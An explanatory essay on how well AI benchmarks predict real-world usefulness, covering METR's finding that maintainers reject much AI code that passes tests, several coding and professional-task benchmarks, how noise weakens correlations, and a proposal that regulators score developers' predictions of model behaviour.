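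METR estimates that the gap widens by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. In the example, the acceptance rate could be anywhere from 36% to 57% because of that uncertainty alone. The estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had led the field at their release. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap appeared to narrow. METR's evidence that the gap is widening is therefore weak, although it has strong evidence that the gap is large.

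The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the later models' acceptance rates and found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one. Its author concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, but the analysis included far too few models to establish that.

The gap also varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. A forecaster who subtracted the average of 24 points would therefore overestimate the pytest result by about 19 points.

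### Newer coding models

METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, included no repeat of the maintainer study with newer models as of 16 November 2026. Several benchmarks instead use grading meant to reflect maintainers' standards.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the FrontierCode test in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks for which maintainers of 36 projects wrote the grading criteria. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set but 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks.

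Automatic tests and language models apply the criteria, so the scores depend on how well maintainers expressed their judgement in advance. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 failed because its code printed a multi-line warning in an unapproved way, although the program's output was identical. A maintainer might have asked for a quick correction instead of rejecting the work.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 tasks with similar criteria but gave partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five of its runs. Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the scores do not show how often those models would succeed on ordinary work. Neither benchmark compares automatic grading with maintainers' decisions on the same code, so neither shows whether the gap METR found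 has changed.

SWE-CoWork, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, seems to show a much larger gap, but much of it could come from requiring every part of an assignment to be right. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed under 8% of the assignments. If an assignment had six independent tests and a model had a 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all six about 6% of the time.

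On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5, and many developers went back to Claude Opus 4.8 until 1 July, which allowed a comparison of the models outside any benchmark. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, the share of these developers' work that projects merged barely changed. The models could still differ in quality, because developers may have spent more time correcting the weaker model's code or given it easier tasks.

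### Professional tasks

Outside programming, one of the most common criteria is GDPval, which includes professional tasks from 44 occupations. Zhu treated it as one of several economic benchmarks, but researchers can also use it as a more realistic standard for judging cheaper tests.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a language model played workers in 43 of GDPval's occupations and wrote at least 50 requests for each. Another language model then compared the answers of ten AI models with those of a reference model. Writing the requests cost under $1,000, while the researchers estimate that GDPval's tasks cost over $500,000.

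Within an occupation, the average rank correlation between models' scores on the occupational test and on GDPval was 0.67. If scores are roughly normally distributed, this means the two put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order. The occupational tests usually predicted GDPval at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, though two of the nine results were not statistically significant.

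With ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation could plausibly reflect a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over occupations removes only some of this noise, because the same models appear in all of them. The models were also older ones, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result concerns how models rank, so it does not show that the cheap tests can predict how often a model's work would match a professional's.

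*ORQA* (2026) compared models' performance levels on its test of professional knowledge with those on GDPval and found mixed results. For lawyers' tasks, models matched or beat professionals at least half the time on GDPval but scored 42.2% on ORQA. For nurse practitioners' tasks, models matched or beat professionals less than a quarter of the time on GDPval but scored 82.8% on ORQA. GDPval requires finished documents, while ORQA tests for specific facts. ORQA also had only three to nine questions for each occupation in the comparison, so a single question could move a score by 11 to 33 points.

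GDPval is itself a substitute for real work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that GDPval sets the boundaries of each task in advance and requires a self-contained digital product. Someone doing the job may first have to work out what the task is, so a test that perfectly predicts GDPval scores could still miss part of the job.

### Two explanations for a weak link

When a test barely predicts a realistic measure, the test may be a poor proxy. Another possibility is that the realistic measure is too noisy, or covers too few systems, to reveal a strong relation. A standard formula from psychology shows how noise weakens a correlation:

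observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems. Suppose the true correlation between a test and the realistic task it stands for is 0.9, and that reliability is 0.9 for the test scores and 0.4 for the task scores. The observed correlation is then 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.54, so the test appears to explain 29% of the variation in task scores instead of 81%.

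Maintainers rejected 32% of previously merged human work, which suggests that their decisions are a noisy criterion. Merged code is also not always good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 9 of 30 merged changes in which AI agents had tried to make programs faster produced no significant gain or made the program slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for merged work by AI agents as for merged human work.

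Maintainers may also reject code for reasons unrelated to its quality. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers gave no reason for closing or flagging most of the AI submissions they considered low-quality. Some relied on intuition, with comments such as "looks AI to me".

Noise alone probably doesn't explain METR's results. A large gap remained after METR adjusted for the human acceptance rate, and the maintainers identified specific faults that the automatic tests had missed. Noise more plausibly explains changes in the order of models with similar scores. Having two maintainers review every change independently would help to distinguish noise from a poor proxy, since their level of agreement would show how reliable maintainers' judgments are. Testing more systems would give a more precise estimate of the correlation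 but would not correct a poor proxy.

### Scoring evaluators' own predictions

Evaluators can check whether their tests predict behaviour in new conditions. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes doing this with *prediction evaluations*, which score both the model and the people who interpret its tests.

In Chan's main example, a developer gives a regulator a model and its test results. The regulator builds new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer. The developer, who is supervised and cannot run the new tests, predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator then compares the predictions with the results of the new tests.

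Poor predictions would suggest that the developer does not understand how its model behaves in new conditions, so its safety claims deserve less trust. The regulator could then demand more testing, require closer monitoring after release or block the release. A developer could also run the exercise internally to decide whether to investigate a model further.

Good predictions provide limited assurance, because a developer might predict a regulator's tests well but fail to anticipate what millions of users will try. The scoring also needs a sensible baseline. Chan suggests that accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions would show poor understanding, but if a model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, a developer can reach 90% accuracy by always predicting success. Chan also proposes comparing the developer's predictions with those of outsiders who know only basic facts about the model, such as its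 size, which would help to expose this problem.

Underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, but developers will tend to overestimate if regulators penalise underestimates more heavily. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind predictions, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

The exercise also takes money and time, because someone must write new tests, keep them secret from the developer and supervise the predictions. Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be a better use of those resources. If nearly all developers predict equally badly, scoring each one separately would add little.

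Chan presents the idea as a proposal and names no organisation that has adopted it. The AIMS competition also scores predictions of hidden results, but no decision to release a model depends on them.
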